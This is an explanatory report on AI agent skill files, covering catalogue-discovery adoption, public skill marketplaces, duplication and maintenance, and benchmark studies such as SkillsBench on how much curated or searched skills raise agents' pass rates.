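If run-time discovery works reliably, an agent could complete tasks that neither its developer nor its user equipped it for, as the ecosystem view predicts. So far, Google has offered a demonstration video in which an agent finds and uses new capabilities, but it does not show how often agents find the right tool or recognise a bad one.

On July 31, 2026, nine weeks after the draft specification appeared, API Evangelist checked 37,751 reachable domains for ai-catalog.json files and found nine publishers, including Zapier, Airtable and Hugging Face. None fully conformed to the standard, though four passed ARD's official test. Two of the failures happened because the specification's identifier format had changed without a numbered release to alert publishers. The sample came from API Evangelist's own catalogue of companies that offer software interfaces, so it probably overstates adoption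 across the web.

Most of ARD's backers had not published catalogues either. API Evangelist checked 127 domains belonging to the eleven organisations listed as contributors and found files from only two, Hugging Face and Cisco. Some backers had built search services. Hugging Face offers an ARD search across thousands of skills, machine-learning applications and MCP servers, most of which it can draw from its existing platform without waiting for other companies to publish catalogues.

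Federation had barely begun. API Evangelist queried four ARD registries, and every referral it received led to another index run by the same operator. It also found that no client searched these registries unless a developer had configured it to. Few agents would therefore read a company's catalogue, so companies had little reason to publish one, and agents had few to search.

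## Public skill marketplaces: what more than a million listings contain

By the summer of 2026, ARD's search services had few catalogues to read, but skills were already plentiful. Anyone can publish a skill by putting a SKILL.md file in a public GitHub repository, and marketplaces help people find and install these skills. The marketplaces differ in who can add skills, which ones users see first and how much anyone checks them.

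### Four kinds of marketplace

SkillsMP indexes skills by crawling GitHub. Authors do not have to submit anything, so some may not know that their skills are listed. Skills that a software project wrote only for its own contributors can appear beside skills meant for everyone. GitHub stars are a poor guide to a skill's popularity because they apply to a whole repository, so a minor skill in a famous project looks as popular as the project itself. SkillsMP also provides no quality ratings, according to *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four marketplaces.

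The second kind, skills.sh, is run by the web-hosting company Vercel and combines a directory with an installer. A user types one command with the name of a repository, and the installer adds the skills it finds there, so anyone with a repository can publish. The site's homepage, *The Agent Skills Directory*, lists 20 compatible products, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. It ranks skills by number of installs, with a separate ranking for the past 24 hours.

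ClawHub accepts uploads from authors and mainly serves OpenClaw, a harness that connects models to outside tools and services. Of the four marketplaces that Cao and colleagues studied, only ClawHub provides version histories. It also publishes the results of security scans.

In the fourth kind, a vendor decides what to include, as in Anthropic's directory of partners' skills and GitHub's curated list of tool servers. Community volunteers maintain claude-plugins.dev, although its name suggests a vendor directory, according to Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*.

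There is little evidence that any of these marketplaces pay authors. Vercel's leaderboard shows installs but no prices, and the studies discussed here measure downloads, stars and ratings rather than earnings. A public SKILL.md file would be hard to sell, since anyone can copy it. Companies have another reason to publish skills, because a skill can lead agents to use their products. Microsoft's skills for its Azure cloud service and skills for Feishu, ByteDance's office software, are among the most installed on skills.sh.

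Two other marketplaces grade their skills, but the grades hardly distinguish one skill from another. SkillHub scores six qualities, including practicality and clarity, and most of the software engineering skills that Cao and colleagues examined scored near the top. SkillNet grades skills as good, average or poor on five qualities, and only 0.5% got a poor grade for executability, which is how reliably an agent can carry out the instructions.

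### Counts that cannot be added up

Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) made the first large count in *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis of Claude Skills*. They collected 40,285 records from skills.sh on February 5, up from about 2,200 twenty days earlier. They dated each skill by when it first appeared on the site, so part of this growth came from listing skills that already existed elsewhere.

| Marketplace | Date | Count | What the count covers |
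| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| skills.sh | mid-January 2026 | about 2,200 | Skills on the site |
| skills.sh | February 5, 2026 | 40,285 | Records collected from the site |
| SkillsMP | June 6, 2026 | 1,640,440 | Listings |
| SkillsMP | 2026, exact date not given | over 2 million | Listings in a research snapshot |
| ClawHub | August 20, 2026 | 76,780 | Records, before any filtering |
| claude-plugins.dev | August 20, 2026 | 47,645 | Records, before any filtering |
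| skills.sh | September 23, 2026 | 1,522,971 | Entries on the all-time leaderboard |

The August figures come from Cheng and colleagues. The larger SkillsMP figure comes from *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which also reports that the marketplace quadrupled in six months. The June figure is broadly consistent with *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reports 1.43 million public skills, nine times as many as three months earlier.

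Summing these counts would include many skills more than once. SkillsMP and skills.sh both draw on GitHub, so the same file can be listed on both. The totals also come from different months and measure different things.

Cao and colleagues ran into these problems when they searched SkillsMP, ClawHub, SkillHub and SkillNet in June 2026. Their 110 search terms returned 775,790 records, but only 29,416 remained after they removed duplicates within each marketplace. Most of this drop is probably because one skill can match dozens of search terms. They then compared repository addresses across the four marketplaces, which reduced the total to 25,139.

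The study then used a set of word rules and a language model to select skills for software engineering, and kept the 13,564 that both methods accepted. The listings for 2,067 of these, or 15%, pointed to repositories that no longer existed.

Only 6.3% of the 11,497 skills in the final set appeared on more than one marketplace. The true overlap may be higher, because the searches covered only a small part of the catalogues and comparing addresses cannot detect copies placed in a different repository.

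### Mostly written advice about software

In *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 138,133 SKILL.md files from 20,556 public repositories, counting identical files once. They searched GitHub, copied known skill repositories and used one registry's index. Software work dominated the collection, with about 53% of the skills dealing with debugging, 51% with documentation, 48% with connecting programs through APIs and 42% with testing. One skill can fall into several of these categories.

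A few publishers supplied much of this material. One repository contained 17,284 of the files, about an eighth of the total, and the top five contained 23.5%, while 47% of repositories had only one skill. Averages across listings can therefore depend heavily on the habits of a few publishers.

Cao and colleagues found that 25% of software engineering skills were for writing code, 21% for testing and 19% for reviewing code. Only 2% were for working out what a program should do. They suggest that people find it easier to write skills for tasks with standard steps and clear results. Tests pass or fail in much the same way on any project, whereas what a program should do depends on what its customers need.

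Most of these skills contained no programs. Cao and colleagues classified 63.8% as instructions alone, 18.6% as documentation, and only 13.6% as mainly scripts, code libraries or complete applications. The average SKILL.md file was 2,078 tokens long, and 90% had no more than 4,150, which is below the format's recommended limit of 5,000. The longest had 37,499, partly because such files often include reference documents and code that an author could have moved elsewhere.

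### Files with nothing to act on

To find obstacles to reuse, Zhang and colleagues ran 31 automatic checks on each file. Fourteen came from the official specification and Claude Code's documentation, and the other seventeen from published work on security and software engineering. The checks included searches for missing descriptions, passwords left in the text and commands that work on only one operating system.

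The checks found at least one problem in 91.8% of the skills, and an average of 2.5 problems per skill. The most common problem, found in 52.3%, was a description that did not say when to use the skill. Shortening the description in the incident-report example to "Files incident reports" would cause this problem. The next most common, at 44.3%, was a heading that repeated the skill's name, which wastes a few tokens but does little harm. The 91.8% figure therefore does not mean that nine in ten skills fail to work. Zhang and colleagues warn against that reading, and they did not run the skills on tasks.

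Researchers tested whether better descriptions make skills easier to find. They built a search index from the descriptions of 20,000 skills and searched it with words from each skill's other metadata. The right skill came first 88.5% of the time when its description passed quality checks and 82.6% when it did not. This suggests that a poor description makes a skill modestly harder to find, although the index matched words, whereas most harnesses ask a model to choose.

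A more serious complaint is that skill files contain a lot of text that doesn't tell the agent to do anything. Zhang and colleagues cite *SkillReducer*, by Gao and colleagues, which found that over 60% of the body text in public skills was non-actionable. Zhang and colleagues' own checks flagged only 3.2% of files for such text or for explaining the obvious. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of the text and the second is a share of files that matched certain patterns. Neither measures how much of the text is useless. In the incident-report skill, "Otherwise the system drops them" is not an instruction, but it helps an agent understand why the order of the steps matters.

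Even so, unnecessary text may distract the agent from its task, as Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) note in *From Anatomy to Smells*.

To find what good skills have in common, Zhang and colleagues also took 2,406 skills from repositories with at least 10,000 stars and read the 419 that passed every check. These tended to contain project-specific knowledge, such as commands and conventions, rather than general advice that a model could produce unaided. One, from the React programming library, is only 24 lines long. The pattern comes from the researchers' reading rather than a measurement. If it holds, the most valuable skills may also be the hardest to reuse, because other projects have different commands and conventions.

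Some of the poorer skills may have started as saved conversations. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that developers solve a problem with an agent, ask it to save the work as a skill, and publish the result with file paths and setup notes still in it, but they did not test this. They report that the 14% of files labeled as AI-generated averaged 3.2 problems, compared with 2.3 for the rest. But many AI-written skills have no such label, and careless authors may be more likely to leave it in.

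### Copies of copies

Exact copies are easy to detect, but many people change a skill slightly before republishing it. Zhu and colleagues built a program that separately compares the metadata, prose and code of two SKILL.md files, then combines the similarities to estimate whether one is a version of the other. In one pair it found, the first skill had 26 blocks of code for testing websites for a security flaw. A second author had moved the code into 24 linked files, so a program that compared only code would have missed the connection, but the first author's name was still in the metadata.

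Of the 137,470 skills checked with this method, 66.8% had at least one near or exact copy in the collection. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, different authors had published the two skills. Counting each group of copies as one skill left 56,043 distinct skills, so the full collection was 2.45 times as large. Removing only exact copies would have left more than 117,000.

At that ratio, two million listings would contain about 800,000 distinct skills. The true number could be lower, since a larger collection is likely to include more copies of each skill. It could also be higher, since some of the matches may be wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested their program on 300 pairs, half of them real copies, and about 95% of the matches it reported were correct. In a real marketplace, almost all possible pairs are unrelated, so the program has many more chances to report a false match.

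Copying also creates problems for users. Jia and colleagues found that 58.73% of skills shared a name with another skill, so a name is often not enough to identify a particular skill. They also describe a complaint from Claude Code users that copied skills are hard to update because they lose the record of their source and version. In the families of similar skills that Zhu and colleagues analysed, 67% of the skills had a better version available.

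Copies are evidence that people reuse one another's work, but they are a poor measure of how many agents benefit, because one person can copy a thousand skills into a collection without running them.

### What authors change after publication

The best evidence of whether authors maintain their skills comes from the GitHub histories that Huang and colleagues studied, which run from September 1, 2025, to April 23, 2026. The researchers started with 296,051 possible skill files from repositories that had more than three stars and more than three uploads in that period. Their final sample of 84,200 left out files with three or fewer recorded changes.

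Even in this relatively active group, 58.5% of skills had fewer than five edits after their creation. Only 4% had more than twenty, and most of those included supporting documents, scripts or project files. Consecutive edits were no more than a week apart in 83.1% of cases and more than a month apart in only 6%. Huang and colleagues infer that authors usually adjust a skill soon after trying it and then leave it alone. However, the format was only six months old when the data ended, so few skills had had time to show long gaps.

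Huang and colleagues looked more closely at the edits to 5,628 skills, all with more than ten recorded changes and from repositories with more than 40 stars. A language model labelled what had changed and why, and its labels agreed with human labels 82% to 91% of the time. About 40% of the changed parts belonged to the workflow, meaning the steps an agent should follow and the rules for checking its work. The other parts that changed most often were background knowledge and the descriptions at the top of the file.

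Half of the changes improved skills that already worked. Skill authors most often added missing information, improved the steps or background knowledge, or made the description easier for an agent to match to a task. About 13% of changes simplified a skill by removing repetition or unneeded material, and complete reorganisations were rare. Authors made some changes for security, but these seldom reduced the number of serious warnings from security scanners.

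Skills most often lacked steps for checking results. Only 35.2% of the 84,200 skills included instructions for the agent to verify its work, and 49.6% covered what to do after a failure. Later edits to the more active skills seldom fixed this, since verification accounted for 4.7% of changed parts and recovery for 7.1%. The incident-report skill would be unusual in having both, because its instructions are to look up the report number and return to an earlier step if the report is missing.

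Cao and colleagues found verification in 73.7% of software engineering skills, about twice the other group's figure. Some of the difference is probably because testing and code review skills, whose whole purpose is checking, make up a large part of their sample. The two groups also defined verification differently. Even by the higher figure, about a quarter of skills include no instruction to check the result, and agents that share one of these skills may all miss the same failure.

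### Installs, forks and adapted copies

A listing shows only that somebody published a file. There is no direct evidence of use for SkillsMP's two million listings as a whole, so their number cannot show how widely skills have spread. The other marketplaces provide somewhat better evidence.

Cheng and colleagues needed skills that people had used, so they looked for at least 100 downloads. Of 113,972 complete records from ClawHub and claude-plugins.dev, 65,048 (57%) met this condition, which suggests that interest extends well beyond a few popular skills. But a download count can include repeated or automated downloads, and it does not measure whether a skill improved anyone's results.

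The most popular skill on skills.sh, Vercel's own find-skills, had 3.5 million installs by September 23. Its name suggests that agents use it to look for more skills. Three publishers accounted for 56 of the 69 most installed skills, with 26 from Feishu, 16 from the developer Matt Pocock and 14 from Microsoft.

Install counts can overstate how often people choose skills and how often agents use them. One group of 23 Feishu skills had 16.6 million installs, an average of about 722,000 each, and the most popular skill in the group had 722,500. Numbers this similar suggest that most people installed the whole set together, so the 16.6 million installs may represent only about 720,000 decisions. An installed skill may also never be used, since models sometimes fail to load skills they need.

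A fork is a user's own copy of a GitHub repository, and it keeps a record of later changes. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, examined all 67,264 public forks of six popular skill repositories, including Anthropic's. Only 6,516 forks, or about 10%, had any uploads from their owners more than five minutes after they were created. Many of those contained no changes to an existing skill. After further filtering, the researchers identified 1,126 adapted versions of published skills.

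This is the clearest evidence that people adapt skills written by strangers to their own work. The number is small compared with the 67,264 forks, but it misses a lot of use. The study excluded forks that only added new skills, and it could not count private copies or people who used a skill unchanged.

Reusing a skill often takes work. Wu and colleagues found that people rewrote a skill's procedure, changed its description so that agents would find it, or translated it for other tools and languages. One change often required another. A hospital that adapted the incident-report skill would have to replace the department codes, and probably the script that confirms each filing, then change the steps that mention them. It would still save the effort of writing a skill from scratch.

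## SkillsBench: how much an expert-written skill adds

Measuring whether a skill helps requires running the same agent on the same task with and without it, because downloads and forks are only evidence that people adopt published skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 87 tasks and 18 configurations. Every configuration did better with skills, and the average pass rate rose 16.6 percentage points, from 33.9% to 50.5%.

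### One task, two conditions

The tasks cover eight fields, and the researchers chose them from 400 submissions by 142 contributors. In one, the agent has to analyse a hedge fund's filings with the US financial regulator, and in another it has to schedule factory jobs around machine maintenance. The contributors estimated that only six of the tasks would take a specialist less than an hour without AI, and that 28 would take more than four hours.

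Each task runs in a container, an isolated computer system that already holds the task's data. The agent gets written instructions and works until it submits a result. A script tests the result, for example by checking that a number is close enough to the correct value. The container includes a folder of curated skills for the task in one condition but not in the other, and nothing else changes. The instructions never mention the skills, so the agent has to notice their names and descriptions and decide whether to load them.

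For each of the 18 configurations, the researchers ran all 87 tasks three times in each of the two conditions, for a total of 9,396 runs. They calculated pass rates by averaging the three runs of each task and then averaging the 87 tasks. Fifteen configurations paired different models with OpenHands, an open-source harness. The other three were Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, each with a model from the company that makes it.

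About 5% of runs earned partial credit, which slightly raises the pass rates. The share of runs with complete solutions rose from 31.3% to 47.7%, almost the same gain as with partial credit included.

The first version of the benchmark, from February 2026, had 84 tasks and seven configurations, and its average gain was 16.2 points. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the current set with an 86-task version from an earlier study and found 79 shared tasks, some with new instructions, skills or environments.

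### Which agents gained

Gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands had the highest pass rate with skills, at 67.3%. Each pass rate has a margin of error of about six points either way, so small differences between configurations mean little.

In Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a separate run by a company that evaluates models, pass rates with skills were within about five points of the original study's for the models tested in both. The gains from skills sometimes differed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, gained 13.6 points in the original study and 21.2 in the rerun.

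The harness also affected the gain. Skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate from 43.0% to 61.2% in Claude Code, but only from 42.1% to 53.1% in OpenHands. With skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored about eight points higher in Google's own harness than in OpenHands.

For Gemini, one likely reason is that it often didn't load the skills in OpenHands. It loaded a task's skills in 54% of runs there, compared with 90% in Gemini CLI. OpenHands runs that loaded a skill passed 68.7% of the time, while the published counts imply that the others passed about 34% of the time, the same as with no skills available. The model may have loaded skills mainly on tasks where they were most useful, so this doesn't prove that loading them every time would have doubled its success. Differences in loading also can't explain the results for Claude Opus 4.7, which loaded the skills slightly less often in Claude Code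 than in OpenHands.

### Which tasks gained

| Field | Gain (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
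| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that models learn less in training about specialised scientific and security procedures than about programming, so written instructions add more for those procedures. If so, about half of the skills published on public marketplaces are in a field where skills add relatively little, because they deal with software work such as debugging.

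However, the averages for whole fields depend heavily on a few tasks. In software engineering, the pass rate on one task, about caching for language models, rose from 1.9% to 94.4%, which accounted for half of the field's gain. The other 15 tasks gained only about six points on average. In cybersecurity, two of the seven tasks gained 81.5 and 59.3 points, while the other five lost nearly two points on average. Across the benchmark, the ten tasks that improved most accounted for almost half the total gain, and the remaining 77 gained an average of about ten points. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 tasks, by 7.4 points at most.

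Four tasks directly test whether sharing skills lets agents do things they otherwise couldn't. Without skills, agents failed all 54 attempts at each task, across every configuration. With skills, pass rates ranged from 55.6% to 81.5%. In the hedge fund task, agents without skills either couldn't find the right filings or misread their tables. The skill explained where the regulator keeps the filings, how they are laid out and how to compare one quarter with another.

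Agents that failed without a skill often lacked a piece of specialist knowledge rather than a general ability. On a flood-risk task, for example, the skill raised the success rate from 1.9% to 68.5%. Agents without it made up their own statistical methods. The skill named the method that US hydrologists use, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and the functions that calculate it. The agents could write the program once they knew which calculation to do.

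### Short skills and long ones

Li and colleagues grouped tasks by the total length of their SKILL.md files. The quarter of tasks with the shortest files gained 19.0 points, and the next quarter gained 21.5. A third group, of 38 tasks, gained 14.5, and the five tasks with the longest files gained only 0.7. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, compared with 10.1 for tasks with four or more.

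This is weaker evidence for short skills than it looks, because each group contains different tasks. A subject that needs long documentation may be harder to explain at any length. Five tasks is also a very small sample. A better test would give agents a short and a long skill for the same task.

Li and colleagues read the records of runs in which skills had lowered the score, and their findings plausibly explain the pattern. Some skills made agents follow a heavier procedure than the task needed, or replaced a better approach that the model would have taken by itself. Others had agents use specialised software that they could not debug. The researchers recommend that skill writers state when a skill does not apply and include a simpler method to fall back on.

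### A library or a better model

Instead of giving an agent skills, a user could switch to a better model. The table compares these choices for two models in OpenHands:

| | Without skills | With skills | Gain from skills (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| Gain from switching to GPT-5.5 (points) | 24.6 | 17.2 | |

Adding the skills to DeepSeek V4 Pro raised the score about as much as replacing the model with GPT-5.5. The 1.4-point difference is well within the margin of error. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the February results, that skills can partly substitute for a larger model.

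But a user can also upgrade the model and add skills together. With skills, GPT-5.5 passed 67.3% of the time, 17.2 points more than DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same skills. If the separate gains from the upgrade and the skills had added up fully, the pass rate would have been 74.7%. The two gains therefore overlap by only about seven points, and most of the gain from the skills remains after the upgrade.

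GPT-5.5 gained fewer points from skills than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it also had fewer failures to correct. Normalised gain, a measure from physics education research, takes this into account:

g = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the pass rate without skills and p₁ is the pass rate with them. The result is the share of the possible improvement that the skills achieved. For GPT-5.5 in OpenHands:

g = (0.673 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.158 / 0.485 ≈ 0.326

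The skills therefore cut its failures by about a third. DeepSeek V4 Pro's normalised gain was 31.8%, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 32.6%. The average across all 18 configurations was 25.5%. Normalised gain can make a small improvement look large when a model already passes nearly every task, but no configuration here was close to that.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a weak model, still scored only 20.1% with skills, lower than 16 other configurations scored without them. It loaded the skills in fewer than half of its runs and passed only 29.8% of the runs in which it did.

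A skill library has a cost advantage when the work is repetitive. In Vals AI's rerun, an attempt with skills cost an average of $0.40 with the model it lists as DeepSeek V4 and $2.54 with GPT-5.5. Skills can also shorten the work. In OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 6.5 minutes per task with skills and 10.0 without, although agents overall were about equally fast in both conditions.

These comparisons leave out the work of writing the skills, and each of the 87 tasks came with its own set. A company that files the same report every day can easily justify writing a skill for it. For a user whose tasks vary, the better model has the advantage of also helping with work that nobody has written a skill for.

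### Whether stronger models gain less

If better models already knew what the skills contain, the library would become less useful with each new release. Comparing successive models from one company, in the same harness, is a rough test of this:

| Models | Without skills | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, then 4.8 | 42.1%, then 45.7% | 11.1, then 8.4 | 19.1%, then 15.5% |
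| MiniMax M2.7, then M3 | 18.1%, then 29.7% | 16.8, then 23.3 | 20.5%, then 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3, then 4.6 (Vals AI) | 19.3%, then 38.2% | 21.3, then 17.6 | 26%, then 28% |

The newer Claude model gained less than the older one, while the newer MiniMax model gained more. For Grok, the gain in points fell but the normalised gain rose slightly. The changes for Claude and Grok are small enough to be due to chance.

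A comparison of all 18 configurations is also inconclusive. The correlation between a configuration's pass rate without skills and its gain in points is almost zero (−0.03). Leaving out Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, changes it to −0.33. That is consistent with stronger models gaining less, but 17 configurations are too few to be confident, and several share a model or a maker.

Some newer models have gained a lot from skills. Vals AI measured a 21.0-point gain for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which passed about 45% of the time without them. Vals AI concludes that skills helped strong and weak models alike, but reports the size of the gain for only ten of the 36 entries. Newer models do not always score higher, even with skills. GPT-5.5 reached 62.2% in OpenHands, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol reached 54.1%.

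So far there is no clear sign that these skills become redundant as models improve. The original study cannot show how much skills help models that already pass most of the tasks, because its best configuration passed only 51.5% without skills. The gain in percentage points must eventually shrink as the pass rate without skills approaches 100%.

### Skills that nearly give the solution

The main criticism of SkillsBench is that its skills fit their tasks too closely. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task that asks which days rivers flooded at US Geological Survey gauges. The task came with three skills. The first explained how to download the water levels, the second gave the web address of the official flood thresholds, and the third contained code for counting flood days. An agent that followed all three had little left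 to work out. The flood-risk task in the current SkillsBench paper uses a different method, so the two may be different versions of one task.

*SkillsBench Review*, an assessment of the February version, makes a similar complaint about the hedge fund task. The task's skill included a script for comparing the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters as in the question. The reviewers also found that the task's author had added every skill file they examined.

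SkillsBench has rules against skills tailored to a single task. Li and colleagues require skills to cover a class of problems and to come from public repositories or the contributor's earlier experience. An automated check looks for file names, constants, expected outputs and sequences of commands taken from the task, and a person then reviews each submission. The *SkillsBench v1.1* release page from BenchFlow, the organisation behind the benchmark, describes the skills as reusable and not specific to a task.

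One person added both the task and the skill, but that does not prove the skill was tailored to the task, because the contributor could have written it earlier. The two quarters in the script are stronger evidence of tailoring, though someone may have removed them since February. The larger weakness is that the rules exclude copied answers but allow a skill that contains just the steps a task needs.

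Li and colleagues' analysis of the ten tasks with the largest gains suggests that closely tailored skills were common among them. Some skills stated the exact file format that the test checked, or a property that the test required of the answer. Some had descriptions so specific that the agent recognised the right skill immediately. The researchers advise skill writers to concentrate on details that matter to the test and that an agent could not infer.

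Such tailoring makes sense for a company's own procedures. The incident-report skill is useful because it spells out what one reporting system requires. But someone who searches a public registry will often find a skill written for a somewhat different system, and SkillsBench doesn't measure how much such a skill helps.

The choice of tasks also favoured skills, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The average gain therefore can't show how often skills help with ordinary work. Every task needed a result that a script could check. *SkillsBench Review* points out that this rules out work such as assessing whether a non-compete clause is enforceable, where expert guidance might matter a great deal.

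The skills were also better than most public ones, averaging 10.1 on the researchers' 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. Li and colleagues call the benchmark an "optimistic scenario". They did not compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length. However, skills that the agents wrote for themselves lowered the pass rate, so extra text alone probably does not explain the gain.

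The 16.6-point average is therefore near the top of what users should expect from a well-matched skill, though the gain could be larger because some agents left useful skills unread. A registry's value also depends on whether it has a suitable skill and whether the agent can find it. Liu and colleagues found that the gains shrink when agents have to search. If a registry had an equally good skill for a quarter of an agent's tasks, and the agent found and used it in half of those cases, the average gain across all its tasks would be about two points, before subtracting any harm from skills that fit badly.

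## Reusing published skills: search among 34,000 and trials in nine configurations

SkillsBench supplied the right skills with each task, but two later studies reran its tasks in conditions closer to a public registry. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues made agents search a large collection of public skills. In October, Cheng and colleagues gave the same skills to nine configurations, then tried alternatives from public marketplaces.

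### Searching 34,198 skills

Liu and colleagues took listings from skills.sh and SkillHub and downloaded each skill's folder from GitHub. They kept skills whose licences permit redistribution and removed unusable files and exact copies, which left 34,198 skills. Many near copies probably remained, because they are common in the marketplaces.

The simplest search used the task description as a single query and returned the skills whose names and descriptions were closest to it in meaning. In agentic search, the agent divided the task into parts, wrote its own queries, read the results and searched again. Depending on the version, it could search by keyword, by meaning, or both.

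To compare the methods, the researchers added SkillsBench's curated skills to the collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. They measured recall, the share of a task's curated skills that appeared in the results. With a single query, the top five results included 47.0% of the curated skills. Agentic search by meaning raised this to 63.1%, and the best version, which also searched the full text of each SKILL.md, reached 65.5%. Agentic search by keyword found only 26.6%, even though the agent could rephrase its queries. Counting the top ten results instead of the top five raised the best version's recall to only 68.3%.

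Search therefore missed about a third of the curated skills. This figure probably makes search look somewhat worse than it was, because a public skill that would have worked equally well still counted as a miss.

### Where the benefit went

The main experiment used 84 SkillsBench tasks, with three runs per task in each of six conditions. For Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, each condition added a difficulty:

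| Condition | What the agent had to do | Pass rate | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | Follow them | 55.4% | |
| Curated skills, no instruction | Decide which to load | 51.2% | −4.2 |
| Curated skills among similar ones, five in total | Tell them apart | 43.5% | −7.7 |
| Search of the collection, curated skills included | Find them | 40.1% | −3.4 |
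| Search of the collection, curated skills removed | Adapt skills made for other work | 38.4% | −1.7 |
| No skills | Work alone | 35.4% | −3.0 |

The curated skills raised Claude's score by 20 points when it was forced to load them, but public skills that it found for itself raised it by only three. Most of the difference came from Claude having to choose which skills to load. When the curated skills were already in its environment, it loaded all of them in only 49% of runs, and in 31% once similar skills were added. Having to choose lowered the score by 11.9 points in total, and having to search lowered it by another 3.4.

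Adapting accounts for the smallest drop, 1.7 points, partly because of the order of the steps. By that stage Claude was making little use of the curated skills, so removing them from the collection had little effect. Having a skill that fitted the task mattered a great deal for two open-weight models. Kimi K2.5 loaded skills much more often than Claude, and its pass rate fell from 33.5% to 19.8% when the curated skills were removed. The pass rate of Qwen3.5-397B fell from 26.7% to 19.7%.

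Kimi's pass rate fell from 21.8% with no skills to 19.8% with only public skills to search, and Qwen's fell from 20.5% to 19.7%. Liu and colleagues conclude that stronger models can ignore irrelevant skills, while weaker ones follow them and waste effort. Consistent with this, Claude loaded skills in only 16% of runs in this condition, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen. But the drops in pass rate amount to about five runs out of 252 for Kimi and two for Qwen, so they are only weak evidence that the public skills harmed these models, though good evidence that the skills didn't help.

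Telling an agent to load its skills is a simple remedy when the skills are good. The instruction raised Qwen's pass rate from 31.6% to 41.2% but made no difference for Kimi, which already loaded a skill in 86% of runs.

### Similar skills are harder than many skills

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as an agent's own library grows in *Demystifying Agent Skills*. For each SkillsBench task, they built pools of 5 to 100 skills. Every pool contained the task's curated skills plus either random skills, skills with similar descriptions, or skills with very different ones.

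Two agents, Gemini CLI and Codex, first had to pick the useful skills without doing the task. In pools of five, an average of 78% of their picks were correct when the other skills were random, but only 53% when they were similar. In pools of 100, the figures were 70% and 44%. The agents therefore picked more accurately from 100 random skills than from five similar ones. Public marketplaces contain many similar skills, though picking a near copy of the right one would do no harm.

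The researchers also ran the tasks with the whole pool available. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the share of opened skills that belonged to the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. SkillsBench tasks come with 2.7 skills on average, so opening all 100 skills would give a share of about 2.7%. Some agents probably did read much of the pool.

Despite this, the average pass rate stayed almost level, at 36.4% with 5 skills and 39.3% with 100. Jiang and colleagues suggest that related skills partly helped agents even when they were not the intended ones. Alternatively, the skills may have made little difference at either size. The experiment had no runs without skills, so it could not rule this out.

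Better search can solve part of the problem. *SkillRet* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) tested how well search models find skills among 6,006 public ones, using thousands of user requests written by a language model, each requiring one to three skills. The best general-purpose model found 76.2% of the required skills in its top ten results. The researchers' own model, trained on 63,259 example requests, found 93.3%. The language model based its requests on the skills' descriptions, so real users' requests may be harder to match.

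Requests that needed several skills were much harder. A small general-purpose model found the right skill for 83.8% of the requests that needed one, but all three for only 1.8% of those that needed three. Training raised these figures to 92.1% and 42.1%. A single query tends to match the main subject of a request and miss the rest, which may be why splitting the task into parts helped Claude in the study by Liu and colleagues.

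### Rewriting skills for the task at hand

Liu and colleagues recovered some of the lost benefit by having the agent rewrite the skills it found. The agent first tried to solve the task with those skills and judged its attempt without access to the test. It then wrote new skills that kept what had helped, corrected what had not, and added what it had discovered. A later run attempted the task with the new skills.

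When the curated skills were in the collection, rewriting raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%, close to the 51.2% it reached when given those skills directly. Claude also loaded a skill in 72% of runs, up from 44%. When the collection lacked the curated skills, rewriting did not help, and the pass rate went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Kimi's pass rate fell from 33.5% to 26.7% even with the curated skills in the collection. The researchers suspect that Kimi misjudged which skills were useful.

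The next test used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks in areas such as system administration and programming. Nobody designed these tasks with skills in mind, so they are a fairer test of a general-purpose registry. Claude passed 57.7% of the tasks without skills, 61.4% with public skills it found itself, and 65.5% after rewriting those skills. Rewriting also helped Kimi and Qwen, which finished 9.6 and 4.4 percentage points above their pass rates without skills.

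One of these tasks was to split a neural network's calculations across several processors. Claude found a skill on dividing the network's weights and another on writing custom functions for training. It loaded only the first, and its program gave wrong results on more than one processor. The rewritten skill combined the relevant parts of both, and the program Claude wrote with it passed every test.

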